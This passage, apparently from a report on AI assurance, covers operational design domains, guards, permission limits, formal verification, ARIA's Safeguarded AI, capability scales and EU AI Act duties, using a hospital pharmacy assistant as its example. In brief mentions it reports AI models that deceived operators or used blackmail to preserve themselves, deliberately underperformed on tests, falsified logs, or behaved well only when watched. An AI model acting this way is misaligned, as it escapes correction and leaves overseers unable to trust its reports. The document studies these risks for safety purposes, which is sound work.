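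| Tools | Record search and a dose calculator, in approved versions | Names and version numbers | Changes that a supplier makes without a new version number |
| Permitted actions | Reading records and drafting answers | Every action that the assistant attempts | What the pharmacist does with the draft |
| Escalation | A second pharmacist takes over within five minutes | Whether someone is logged in, and how fast they respond | Whether they think about the case before they approve it |

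The draft is useful even before anyone writes software to enforce it. The hospital can compare the draft with its own target domain and discover, say, that some nurses write notes in Welsh. It can then send those cases to a person or pay for tests in Welsh.

The facts in the last column are the most dangerous because the software cannot check them, so they remain assumptions. If a nurse types a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, every check the software can make will still pass, and the assistant will appear to be inside its ODD. The hospital must make these assumptions true in some other way. For example, it could buy scales that send the weight to the record in kilograms, so that nobody has to type it.

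The pharmacist's role also needs a precise description. A pharmacist who reads every draft is like the driver of a level 2 car, who supervises all the time. One who steps in only when the assistant requests help is like the person in a level 3 car, and won't receive a request if the assistant fails to detect that it has left its ODD.

A safe state is harder to find for a general-purpose AI system than for a car, which can usually park. When a patient needs a dose immediately, going silent does not make the patient safe, so the assistant must pass the question to a person who can answer in time. A payroll assistant that stops halfway leaves half the staff unpaid, and a coding agent that stops while moving a database may leave neither copy usable. Each deployment needs its own safe state, and testers have to check that the assistant can reach it from the middle of a task.

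### Free text and changing tools

A railway engineer can divide curves into classes because curvature is a number, so every real curve falls into some class and the computer can generate new ones from it. Questions have no such scale. "Is 400 milligrams safe per dose?" and "Is 400 milligrams safe per day?" differ by one word and may need opposite answers. A tester could declare a class called "questions about children's doses", but nobody knows how to sample evenly from everything people might write in it.

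A conversation can also leave the ODD while every measurable attribute stays the same. A pharmacist who has been asking about a patient might then ask about her own son, who is at home with a fever and has no record at the hospital. The account, computer, language and drug list have not changed, so only the meaning of the message shows that the assistant should now refuse or ask for more information.

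Another language model could judge whether each question is inside the ODD, but it would make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of questions are outside, and that the judge catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Of 10,000 questions, it would catch 95 of the 100 that are outside and wrongly flag 198 that are inside. About two-thirds of the handovers would therefore be unnecessary, and pharmacists may start to dismiss them without reading. A less sensitive judge would raise fewer false alarms but miss more questions outside the ODD.

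Tools cause a different problem. With a web search tool, every page on the web becomes part of the assistant's environment, including pages that don't exist yet. The hospital could suspend and retest the assistant whenever a tool changes, which is realistic for a record search and a calculator. It is much less realistic for an office assistant connected to dozens of services that update automatically every week. A coding agent that installs packages gives itself new tools during a task, so a complete list of its tools would be out of date before the task was finished.

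Wiesbrock's frequencies apply to text better than his classes do. The hospital can use its logs to count how many questions concern children, arrive at night or mention more than one drug, and then balance a test set to match. These counts, like replayed conversations, don't cover questions that nobody has asked yet.

### A small domain for each guard

An operational design domain (ODD) need not cover everything a system does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an approach in which engineers place little trust in the AI itself and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that can override it. In a car, a guard might be a conventional radar that triggers the emergency brake. A single guard for all conditions tends to intervene too often, because of false alarms, and too crudely, because it can only brake hard.

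Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each with its own small domain, or micro-ODD. In dense traffic, forward-looking radar with emergency braking may work well. On a highway, a guard would do better to look further ahead with cameras, interpret the images without AI, and reduce speed. A separate detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the guard. Engineers choose these domains to suit what each guard can reliably detect and do, so the boundaries need not match those of an ordinary ODD.

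In the pharmacy, a guard for children's doses could stop any draft if the record lacks a weight, the weight is implausible for the child's age, or the dose is over the limit. Adults would have a different guard. The detector would need only the date of birth in the patient's record, so it would not have to interpret free text. If a nurse records a six-year-old's weight as 44 kilograms instead of 44 pounds, the guard stops the draft and somebody discovers the mistake. The method would not catch the same mistake for an adult who weighs 150 pounds, because some adults weigh 150 kilograms.

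The comparison with age matters because a guard that only multiplied the recorded weight by the limit would repeat the assistant's mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about cars. Engineers can verify a guard that relies on the same model of the world as the system it guards, but an error in that model makes both fail. Suppose the assistant proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 drafts and the guard misses 1 in 100 dangerous doses. If the misses are independent of the cause of the error, a dangerous dose gets through once in 100,000 drafts. If all the dangerous doses come from wrong weights that the guard also uses, the rate remains 1 in 1,000.

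The approach also depends on the detector, since choosing the wrong domain activates the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is rather simple and that conventional software might manage it. This is plausible if a date of birth is enough to identify the domain, but much less so if the detector has to recognise, from the wording of a private chat alone, that a conversation about homework has turned into one about self-harm. Each new guard also needs its own requirements, tests and maintenance, and a case that falls between two domains may have no suitable guard.

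### Limits on accounts, tools and actions

The hospital can also restrict what the assistant is able to do. Like the payment filter in the payroll office, this restriction changes what testers have to show. If the assistant's account has no permission to place orders, testers only need to show that the ordering system rejects every order from that account.

Testing this may take an afternoon. If the ordering system offers 12 operations and the hospital has 3 kinds of account, the tester has 36 combinations to try. The result doesn't depend on how unusual the patient is or how cleverly a message is worded, so the tester doesn't need to know what people will write. As with the payment filter, the tester must also check for other ways to produce the same effect.

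Enforced limits work less well against harm caused by permitted actions. The assistant is allowed to draft answers, for example, but a draft with the wrong dose can injure a patient if the pharmacist trusts it. Harmless permissions can also cause harm in combination. An assistant that may read patient records and send email can leak the records, but testing each permission separately would not reveal this. Twelve operations form 66 pairs, which a tester can check by hand, but also thousands of longer sequences.

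Limits on the input can restore some of the railway engineer's advantage. The hospital could replace the chat box with a form that asks for a drug, an age, and a weight with a compulsory unit. Testers could then divide the numbers into classes and sample them as Wiesbrock does. But a pharmacist with an unusual question would have nowhere to type it, and the hospital may have bought a general-purpose assistant to handle such questions. Limits on actions have a similar drawback. Each one blocks something that staff will eventually want to do, and each exception the hospital grants weakens the claim.

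### Specialised systems in place of general ones

In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, a passage from a New York Times article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that the industry has been unable to guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions. He mentions studies in which models deceived their operators or resorted to blackmail when their self-preservation was threatened. More specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driverless cars, "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower", he writes.

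The argument is convincing for the misbehaviour that Marcus lists, since a program that outputs only protein shapes can't blackmail anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby support part of the argument. They think engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function by looking at that function and its surroundings. For instance, a system for medical advice has no need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, and its designers can make such queries impossible. With a general-purpose model, engineers would have to consider every function and every environment.

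A narrow system such as a driverless car will not threaten its passengers, but it can still make ordinary mistakes and may fail to see a pedestrian. The railway camera has a very narrow job, yet engineers still cannot ensure its safety on unrestricted track. Bloomfield and Rushby consider specialised AI difficult to verify too, because its learned parts usually have no specification and nobody fully understands how they work. They allow that properly sampled tests might be enough where only modest confidence is needed. Hazards can also be hard to foresee. They cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who analysed an AI system for monitoring prescription drugs and found hazards in its social and organisational surroundings that nobody had recognised.

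It is often unclear what counts as a specialised system. Many single-purpose products, including the pharmacy assistant, have a general-purpose language model inside. The assistant's prompt and guards narrow what people can easily do with it, but the model keeps its other abilities, and someone may find a way to reach them. To follow Marcus strictly, a company would have to gather enough data and train a separate model for pharmacies. Pharmacies, payroll offices and software companies would each need their own system, with its own ODD and tests. A pharmacist whose specialised tool can't answer a question might also get round the restriction by asking a public chatbot on her phone, where none of the hospital's limits apply.

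The hospital could instead divide the work. An ordinary program would calculate the dose from the age, weight and drug in the record, and the general-purpose model would only explain the result and find the relevant page of the handbook. The calculator's ODD would be short, and nearly every entry would be checkable, except whether the record is accurate. The model could still mislead a pharmacist by misdescribing the result, so the screen should show the calculator's figure directly.

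These measures help the hospital more than the model's developer. The hospital can write down the conditions in its pharmacy and keep the assistant out of the children's ward until someone has tested it there. The developer sells the same model to thousands of other customers, many of whom will never write an ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general-purpose tool faces more demands than any single application built on it and should perhaps meet a higher standard of assurance, although this seems harder to provide.

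## Claims about environments that were not tested

The developer of a general-purpose AI system can't keep it out of every untested environment, so any general claim about the system covers environments outside the tests. A count of test runs without failures cannot justify such a claim. Some researchers hope to justify it with a proof about a mathematical model of the environment. Others try to predict a system's success on a new task from how demanding the task is.

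### Assumptions that a machine can monitor

A proof about a machine needs a description of its surroundings. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the usual form as

E, M ⊨ P

which means that the machine M has the property P in every environment that fits the description E. This is close to the relation K, S ⊢ R, with E in the place of the environment assumptions.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain why E was manageable in the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers. A driver exchanges a well-defined set of signals with its surroundings, so engineers could let E include every sequence of signals that the rules allow, even those that never occur. A driver that passed against this broader E would also pass in the real computer.

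For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that the environment model E should contain. E is also not useful if it allows too many behaviors. If pedestrians in the model can do anything, the verifier will report that one could leap in front of the car at any moment, and engineers will have to sort through many false alarms.

Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest working backwards from the property. The engineer derives assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee it, and the machine monitors those assumptions while it runs. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from other objects. The hospital shuttle can illustrate the calculation. At 15 miles per hour it covers 6.7 metres a second. Suppose that it reacts within half a second and that its sensors detect every stationary obstacle 12 metres ahead. If its brakes slow it by b metres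 per second every second, it stops after

6.7 × 0.5 + 6.7² / (2b)

metres. This is less than 12 as long as b is at least 2.6. On a dry road, where b might be 4, the shuttle stops after 9 metres. On wet leaves, where b might be 2, it needs almost 15 and hits the obstacle.

The ideal assumption is the weakest one that still guarantees the property, because it lets the shuttle drive in the most conditions. But the shuttle also has to check the assumption quickly, and a human operator may need to understand it. The shuttle can't measure its grip until it brakes, so its makers might settle for "the road is dry", which is stronger than necessary but easier to check. When the road is wet, the shuttle could slow to 10 miles per hour, where it can stop within 12 metres even on leaves. These limits are derived from the proof, unlike those of an operational design domain, which people declare in advance.

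Seshia and colleagues had derived assumptions of this kind only in simple cases, and said the method needed more research before it was practical. Some assumptions are also impossible to monitor from inside the machine. For example, if the shuttle's sensors miss a pedestrian, it receives no sign of the error.

They also suggest that engineers specify the property to be proved for the whole vehicle, because nobody can write an exact specification for the component that recognises pedestrians. For example, "keep at least this distance from any object" is easy to state precisely without referring to machine learning.

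### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous AI systems to provide guarantees about environments that were not tested. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, before a better theory of engineering brought failures below 0.4% per decade. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the modelled world.

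Here is an invented example. An AI system chooses the dose that a pump gives a patient at the end of each hour. The world model assumes that the patient's body clears at least 20% of the drug every hour. The safety specification requires that the body never contain more than 50 milligrams. If x is the amount at the start of an hour and u is the next dose, the amount afterwards is at most

0.8x + u

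The verifier is a short program that rejects any dose above 10 milligrams. If the current amount x is at most 50 and the dose u is at most 10, the new amount is at most 40 + 10 = 50. A patient who starts within the limit therefore stays within it for as long as the pump runs, whatever doses the AI proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it an advantage that the AI itself need not be interpretable.

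The proof covers every sequence of doses, which no number of tests could do. It depends on assumptions that it does not check:

| Assumption | How it might fail | What could reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The body clears at least 20% an hour | Failing kidneys clear only 10%, and the amount climbs towards 100 milligrams | A blood test |
| The drug comes only from the pump | A nurse also gives a tablet | The drug chart, if she records it |
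| The pump delivers the dose it is told to | A valve sticks | A flow meter |
| 50 milligrams is safe | The patient is a child | The patient's record |

Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 1,000, the pump's guarantee holds with a probability of at least 93% for three days, but this lower bound falls to 49% for thirty days. The proof does not provide ε, so somebody has to estimate it from data or judgement, and the final figure is only as reliable as that estimate.

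Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by their foundations, from level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect, such as a language model that imitates a bank's tools, is at level 1. Level 3 requires a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, as a pharmacologist could audit the pump's one inequality. At level 4, the model would be a proven simplification of the laws of physics.

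People are the hardest part of an environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of actions a person might take and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. This approach has the same difficulty as generous environments. If the pump's world model allows a nurse to add up to 10 milligrams every hour, the only fixed hourly dose that passes is zero.

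The safety specification becomes harder to write as the task becomes more general. The pump's specification is a number of milligrams. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the harm may depend on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

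### Whether the world is too complex to model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, which would be very hard to obtain. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss them. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the same objection about biology and describes some proposals as requiring something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

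Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells which researchers must infer from data. But they give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

1. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable.
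2. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. If it can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.
3. Every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The first reply is correct, but a guarantee for an open environment may then be too weak to use. The second applies only to harm that takes elaborate planning. An assistant can cause an overdose without an accurate model of anything. Also, an AI with accurate knowledge may hold it in a form that no verifier can use. The third is the most persuasive, since a hospital can check a written list of assumptions. But some strategies rely on much simpler assumptions than others. Replaying last month's questions relies on next month's being similar, which staff can check by counting the questions, without a theory of how kidneys work.

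In the comments on Dickson's post, a defender of the approach agreed that the transition to provably safe technology would be very difficult, but argued that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. The pump shows how this might work. Because the AI could affect the patient only through an hourly dose, the pump's makers could use a cautious inequality instead of complete rules for the human body. A public chatbot can affect people through anything it writes, and nobody has proposed a comparable inequality for that. Restricting proofs to bounded tasks therefore answers Dickson's objection for those tasks but leaves the general-purpose system without a guarantee. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk also supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

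### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple and funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2024) described the aim as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs to give AI systems the kind of assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme was to demonstrate this in physical systems such as the electricity grid.

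The plan has since changed twice. ARIA had intended to hold a competition and pay a team to develop specialised AI for building world models and proofs. It cancelled the competition in November 2025 because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. The £18 million set aside for the team went to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity, although it will let existing physical projects finish. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* explains that another round of applications closes on 31 October 2026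 and that a separate team will attack each system the winners verify.

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, also revised the programme's political aim. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme ends in late 2027.

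ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so they do not show that the original idea was unworkable, but they do mean that nobody is about to demonstrate it for an assistant used by the public. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall, a program that decides which network traffic may pass. A firewall has a well-defined interface, like the device drivers in Seshia and colleagues' account. There is good precedent in an American military programme, cited by Ammann, in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing proofs used to grow too fast as software got larger, but ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

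The new plan keeps two ideas from the older research. Ammann expects AI to produce more proofs than people can read, so people would audit the specifications and assumptions instead. She also wants software that checks, while a system runs, whether observations still fit the mathematical model of its environment.

### Rating tasks by their demands

Nobody can model every workplace, so another approach is to look for features that tasks in many workplaces share. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Five concern branches of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely it is that the question has appeared in books or on the internet, and volume, or how long a competent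 person would need to answer it. Volume matters because small chances of error add up. A model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. That question might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of each. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared a sample of these with ratings agreed on by five people, and the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale.

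To measure a model's ability on one scale, they use only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They work out the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here d is the level of demand and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The ability a is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1, it would answer 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions correctly.

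An ability measured this way does not depend on the mix of questions, unlike the accuracy of the cat and dog classifier. Llama got 62% of the science questions right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

A tester can compare a model's 18 abilities with the demands of a new task. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is below the task's demand. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program, called an assessor, for each model. The assessor estimates the model's chance of success on a question from the question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess.

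They tested assessors for 15 models and compared them with programs that predict success from the text of the question. On new questions similar to those in training, the assessors were about as good as the best of these programs at telling successes from failures. Their probabilities were considerably more accurate, so when they forecast a 90% chance of success, the actual success rate was closer to 90%. On tasks and benchmarks that were not in their training data, the assessors predicted substantially better than the best alternative. This is good evidence that the ratings describe something that carries over from one task to another. The text-based programs probably did worse because they learned wording that happens to accompany failure in one benchmark but doesn't predict it in the next.

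The hospital could have an assessor check each question and send it to a pharmacist when the forecast is low. It would first need to compare some forecasts with results on its own questions, because the "new benchmarks" were published collections of written questions, most with a definite answer. Most of them also required no understanding of other minds, so there is little evidence on that ability. *Scales++* (2025) has since used the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

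Rare failures are harder to predict, because a curve centred on 50% success is a poor guide to failures that occur once in 10,000 questions. If k is 1, Llama would fail even level 0 questions more than 1% of the time, and a model would need an ability about nine levels above the demand to succeed 99.99% of the time. Real curves may be steeper, but testers would still need many thousands of easy questions to measure failure rates this low.

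### Claims within a hierarchy of domains and tasks

Zhou and colleagues describe tasks by what they require, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues want agent developers to describe them by their place in a hierarchy of industries. They recommend basing the upper levels on the North American Industry Classification System, which divides the economy into sectors such as healthcare and then into narrower industries. Existing benchmarks would supply the tasks within each industry. A developer would then mark the part of the hierarchy in which an agent performs consistently well.

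They also suggest including a figure in the claim, for example that an agent can complete bookings on at least 80% of airline websites without human help. The formula for clean tests applies if the tester counts websites instead of bookings. If the agent succeeds on all 14 websites drawn at random from a list of all airlines, the tester can be 95% confident that it works on at least 80% of them. A thousand bookings on one airline's site would not support the claim. Even a correct claim doesn't identify the websites on which the agent fails.

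The hierarchy makes claims more precise, but it does not justify extending them to neighbouring branches. An industry classification puts a hospital and a car factory in different sectors, although their payroll offices do nearly the same work. It puts calculating a child's dose close to answering a complaint because both happen in the hospital, although the two tasks have little in common. Demand ratings would be a better guide to which results carry over, while the hierarchy would be more useful for telling a buyer which environments have been tested.

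Zhang, Yang and colleagues also warn against confusing a method that generalises with an agent that generalises. A method may produce a good household agent from household data and a good web agent from web data, even if neither agent can do the other's job well. A developer who cites both successes has shown that the method generalises, but not that the one agent a customer buys will work in both areas.

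### Competence and harm

Some harm comes from a lack of ability. If a dose calculation requires more quantitative reasoning than the assistant has, an assessor can predict the mistake before a patient receives the drug. More ability makes other harms worse. A model that knows little chemistry can't give useful instructions for a nerve agent, however willing it is, so a low ability score can rule out some kinds of misuse, provided the model did not underperform on purpose. A high score shows only that the model could help, not whether it would.

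Demand ratings also cannot reflect facts that are missing from the question. The pharmacist and the anonymous visitor ask about a painkiller in the same words, so their questions get the same ratings and the assessor makes the same forecast. The assessor may correctly forecast that the model will state the higher limit accurately in both cases, but that answer is harmful on the website.

Misbehaviour such as pretending to search the web reflects a model's tendencies more than its abilities. Zhou and colleagues say that others could extend their scales to such tendencies, including those that affect safety or fairness, but their experiments measured only ability. A rubric could, for example, rate from 0 to 5 how much a model would gain by falsifying a log. The fitted curve would then give the gain at which the model falsifies the log half the time, but a hospital would want to know the gain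 at which it does so once in 10,000 times.

Such a scale would work only if misbehaviour rises steadily with temptation. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking would not fit, because the rubric leaves out whether the model thinks it is being checked. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking of models from everyday chat closely matched one from tests of serious misconduct, which is some evidence that tendencies carry over between environments. But a ranking does not show how often any of the models would misbehave in a new environment, such as a pharmacy.

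## How law and release policy divide the checking

Nobody can yet say reliably how an assistant will behave in a pharmacy where it hasn't been tested, so someone has to test it there. For certain environments, the European Union's AI Act determines who must do this. It gives some duties to the developer of a general-purpose model and others to whoever turns the model into a product for a risky job, so each has less to check.

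### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Many of the Act's duties fall on the provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. A business that builds an application on someone else's model is therefore usually a provider. In the Act, "deployer" means an organisation that uses the application in its work, such as the hospital.

A provider narrows its task by declaring an intended purpose. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's manual says that pharmacists may use it to draft answers about doses for adults. That stated use works much like an operational design domain, except that the definition doesn't require the assistant to detect when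 someone uses it outside those limits.

The company can't ignore children just because the manual excludes them, since it must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Anyone who knows hospitals can foresee that a pharmacist on a night shift will ask about a child. The company does not have to consider everything a person might type, but "reasonably" is inexact, and a company and a regulator could disagree about what it covers.

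The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, and AI for listed uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment. The pharmacy assistant could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, and the rest of this example treats it as high-risk.

The concept of intended purpose suits a railway camera better than a general-purpose AI system. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the concept to product safety law. They note that GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, came out in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the Act. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose systems only after the release of ChatGPT, which Boine and Rolnick compare to fitting a square peg into a round hole. They were criticising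 a draft, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) still describes the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and agents as harder to discern.

### Who checks the pharmacy assistant

The Act's duties for models apply in addition to its duties for systems, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that different companies may be responsible for each. In the pharmacy, the main duties are as follows.

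| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Give businesses that build on the model information about it; if the model poses systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| The software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, test the assistant, and show before selling it that it meets the Act's requirements |
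| The hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the assistant, and monitor how it works |

A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, for example by harming public health or security.

The division changes if, instead of buying the pharmacy product, the hospital subscribes to a general office assistant for writing letters and the head pharmacist sets it up to propose doses. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The hospital would then have to do the work in the second row of the table as well as the third.

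The company that sold the office assistant is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the hospital. Under a 2026 amendment, this help includes adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. If the company knows that the assistant often confuses pounds with kilograms, it has to tell the hospital.

However, the company owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company can fairly refuse a use it never wanted, but the refusal needs only a sentence in the terms of use, and a hospital that overlooks it must then check the assistant without knowing its recorded faults. A software company that builds a pharmacy product on a supplier's model is better protected, because the two companies must agree in writing what information and access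 the supplier will provide, and this rule has no similar exception.

An organisation may also become a provider by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". The payroll office could become a provider in the same way if a manager pasted job applications into the payroll assistant.

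The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as National Law Review and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explain. It did not change the dates for the duties on models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the extra time for older models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
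| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

If the pharmacy assistant is a medical device, its provider therefore has almost two more years before the Act's high-risk duties apply, but medical device law already applies.

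### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a detailed guide for developers on evaluating models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. Under its own terms, following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act.

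Every developer that signs must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. A wrong dose in one pharmacy would not be a systemic risk, so the software company and the hospital still have to check for it.

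The tests must match "the expected use context", for example by giving the model equivalent tools. Developers must consider the integrations they plan for the model, as well as those already in use for similar models if they know of them and can't exclude a similar use of their own. For instance, if competitors' models already work as coding agents, a developer should not test for cyberattack skills only in a chat window, because access to a command line may let the model do things it couldn't do in a chat.

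This rule is sensible, but it covers only integrations that the developer knows about. If a hospital connects the assistant to its ordering system without telling the developer, the developer's tests will not cover that environment. The rule is also part of assessing systemic risks, so a developer can satisfy it without checking whether any dose is right.

The Code requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore what the model does without a fixed list of tasks, to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". It sets no minimum amount of this testing. Testers who try 2,000 varied situations have an 86% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 such situations, but only a 2% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1 in 100,000. They must also recognise the behaviour as a problem.

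Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how the developer assumes people will use the model and build it into other systems, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. In the relation K, S ⊢ R, the developer must write down part of K and say when it might fail. The report also contains most of S, because it must include the developer's behaviour specification, with the order of priority among instructions.

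The report also contains at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Five samples can show the AI Office what kind of test the developer ran, but they are far too few to verify a failure rate.

### Whether to regulate models or uses

Some researchers think that a law should concern itself mainly with uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules aimed at a model can miss where risk arises:

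1. Systems that screen job applicants, borrowers or tenants all help people make decisions, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation. One set of rules can cover them.
2. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and suggest code. Unsuitable stories, invented court cases and insecure software have little in common.
3. A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out the details that make each use risky. What remains are technical properties, such as the amount of computing used in training.
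4. These properties are easy to measure, but often say little about harm.

A threshold for computing power could exempt a program that needs little computing but spreads misinformation, and cover a large but harmless climate model. Companies can also design around technical rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of seed producers who, faced with EU legislation on crops altered with recombinant DNA, turned to chemicals and radiation. These cause random mutations and may create comparable or greater risks.

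Wang and colleagues have the same objection to relying on pre-release tests. SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before making it available. They respond to the bill by arguing that harm also depends on the users, the application and the organisation around it. The painkiller question supports this, since the same answer can help a pharmacist and harm an anonymous visitor.

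However, the people responsible for a use are arguably often unable to test the model. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications for evaluators include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures and, where appropriate, to its internal activity. For most systemic risks, the Code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for an evaluation. A hospital pharmacy has none of these resources, and could not find out whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A thousand hospitals testing separately would also repeat much of the same work.

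Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say the original developers should not escape responsibility, because these developers keep access to the core components and can control the systems they release. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, likewise proposes dividing duties by principles that include control and foreseeability. By that standard, the developer should check whether the model confuses units in general, and the hospital should check which units its nurses use.

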